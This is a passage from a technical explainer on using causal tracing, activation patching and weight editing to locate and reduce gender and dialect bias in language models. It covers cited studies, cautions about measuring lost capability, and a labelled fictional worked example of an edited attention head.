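Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a fact's causal location in a model predicts the best layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J reproduces correctly and located each one with causal tracing, the noise-and-restore test that Cai and colleagues later applied to gender. Then they edited one feed-forward layer at a time to make the model give a false answer.

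The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. In layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to rewrite, with a correlation of −0.13. Little variation was left for tracing to explain, since the average success rate was above 96% in every tested layer except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those tests, the layer explained 58.5% on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute.

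An edit to a late layer could remove a model's preference for "she" after "nurse" even if that preference came from an early feed-forward network. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a bias originates.

The exact figures are less likely to carry over. Hase and colleagues predicted editing success for each fact, whereas an engineer usually chooses one site for all sentences and needs only the average profile to be right. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing and editing across layers, also for facts. The two profiles correlated at 0.98 in LLaDA, a model that writes by filling in masked words, but how closely they matched depended on the model.

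#### Direct tests on bias

Two studies from 2026 tested the link on social bias and got different results. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. For each of six layers, they measured how much replacing the activations changed the answer, then weakened the layer's feed-forward weights and measured the change in a gender bias score. Weakening the layer with the second-largest replacement effect improved the score by only 0.003, while weakening a vision layer with little more than half that effect improved it by 0.183.

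Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.33. The effect sizes in their table give a correlation of about −0.18, but with six layers neither value is distinguishable from zero. One vision layer gave identical results at every edit strength, so the edit may never have reached it. Zhao and colleagues warn that the other vision layers may have improved only because the model received less visual information and answered "no" by default.

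In all six models in the dialect study, steering four layers chosen by causal tracing reduced the preference for standard English more than steering four random or four middle layers. Steering random layers still produced 30% to 70% of that reduction. Part of the traced layers' advantage may come from their weighting rather than their location, because the study weighted them by their tracing effects and weighted the other layers equally.

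The two results may differ because one edit was more like the test used to choose its site. The dialect study found its layers by restoring hidden states and then steered hidden states, whereas Zhao and colleagues found their site by replacing activations but then scaled weights. In Hase and colleagues' experiments, tracing predicted edit success best when the edit used the same noisy input as the trace. An engineer who plans to edit values should therefore choose the site by patching values.

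The control needs more than one random site. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* compared its selected neurons with a distribution of results from random neurons, using the same settings. The selected neurons did better on both stereotypes and language modelling, except that language modelling fell slightly for occupations. ATLAS similarly compared its selected layers with random, middle and low-ranked layers. The engineer should also tune the intervention strength separately at each site, as the dialect study did, because a strength that suits one layer may be too weak for another.

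### Measuring what the model lost

Debiasing can reduce general ability, as Joniak and Aizawa found on GLUE. General tests detect this loss but can miss a narrower one. In the dialect study, steering changed scores on MMLU and on a set of school mathematics problems by at most 2.5 points, but perplexity on standard English rose by 19.4% in Phi-3, compared with less than 5% in the other five models.

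General tests also contain few questions that depend on gender, so the engineer should check separately that the model still prefers "she" after "The woman said that" and still uses a pronoun already given in the text.

Other biases can get worse too. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), targeted edits reduced gender and race bias by 6% to 34% without making the model worse at recognising names. The same approach increased bias about education by 75.5%, while a different way of selecting what to edit reduced it by 30.7%. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also warns that reducing one bias can worsen others. After editing a model to reduce gender bias, an engineer should at least run the race and religion parts of the same bias test.

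### A fictional example

In this invented case, one head in layer 6 of a decoder has a high query-stage score for "nurse". An engineer retrains the head's query and key matrices with a penalty on that score. The output measure is the difference in $D$ between the prompts "The nurse said that" and "The engineer said that", where $D$ is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "she" to that of "he".

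| Measurement | Original | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-stage score | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| Average query length | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Average key length | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Attention from "nurse" to "she" and "he" | 0.30 and 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.11 | 0.20 and 0.20 |
| Difference in $D$ | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 |

After the first edit, the query-stage score fell by more than two thirds, but the output didn't change. Training had halved the length of the queries and doubled the length of the keys. The detector multiplies queries by queries, so its difference $d$ fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The model multiplies queries by keys, so the two changes cancel and the products are the same as before.

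The engineer restores the original weights and penalises the difference between the real attention weights instead. The head now attends equally to both pronouns, but the output difference falls by only 0.1. Patching the original model shows that the head's whole output accounts for 0.1 of the original 3.0 difference, while the feed-forward output at "nurse" in layer 2 accounts for 1.5. The head was biased but had little influence on the prediction, so the feed-forward network is the better place to intervene next.

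If patching the head had changed $D$ by 1.2 in the original model, the likely explanation would be that another head had taken over after the edit. Patching every head again in the edited model would show which one.
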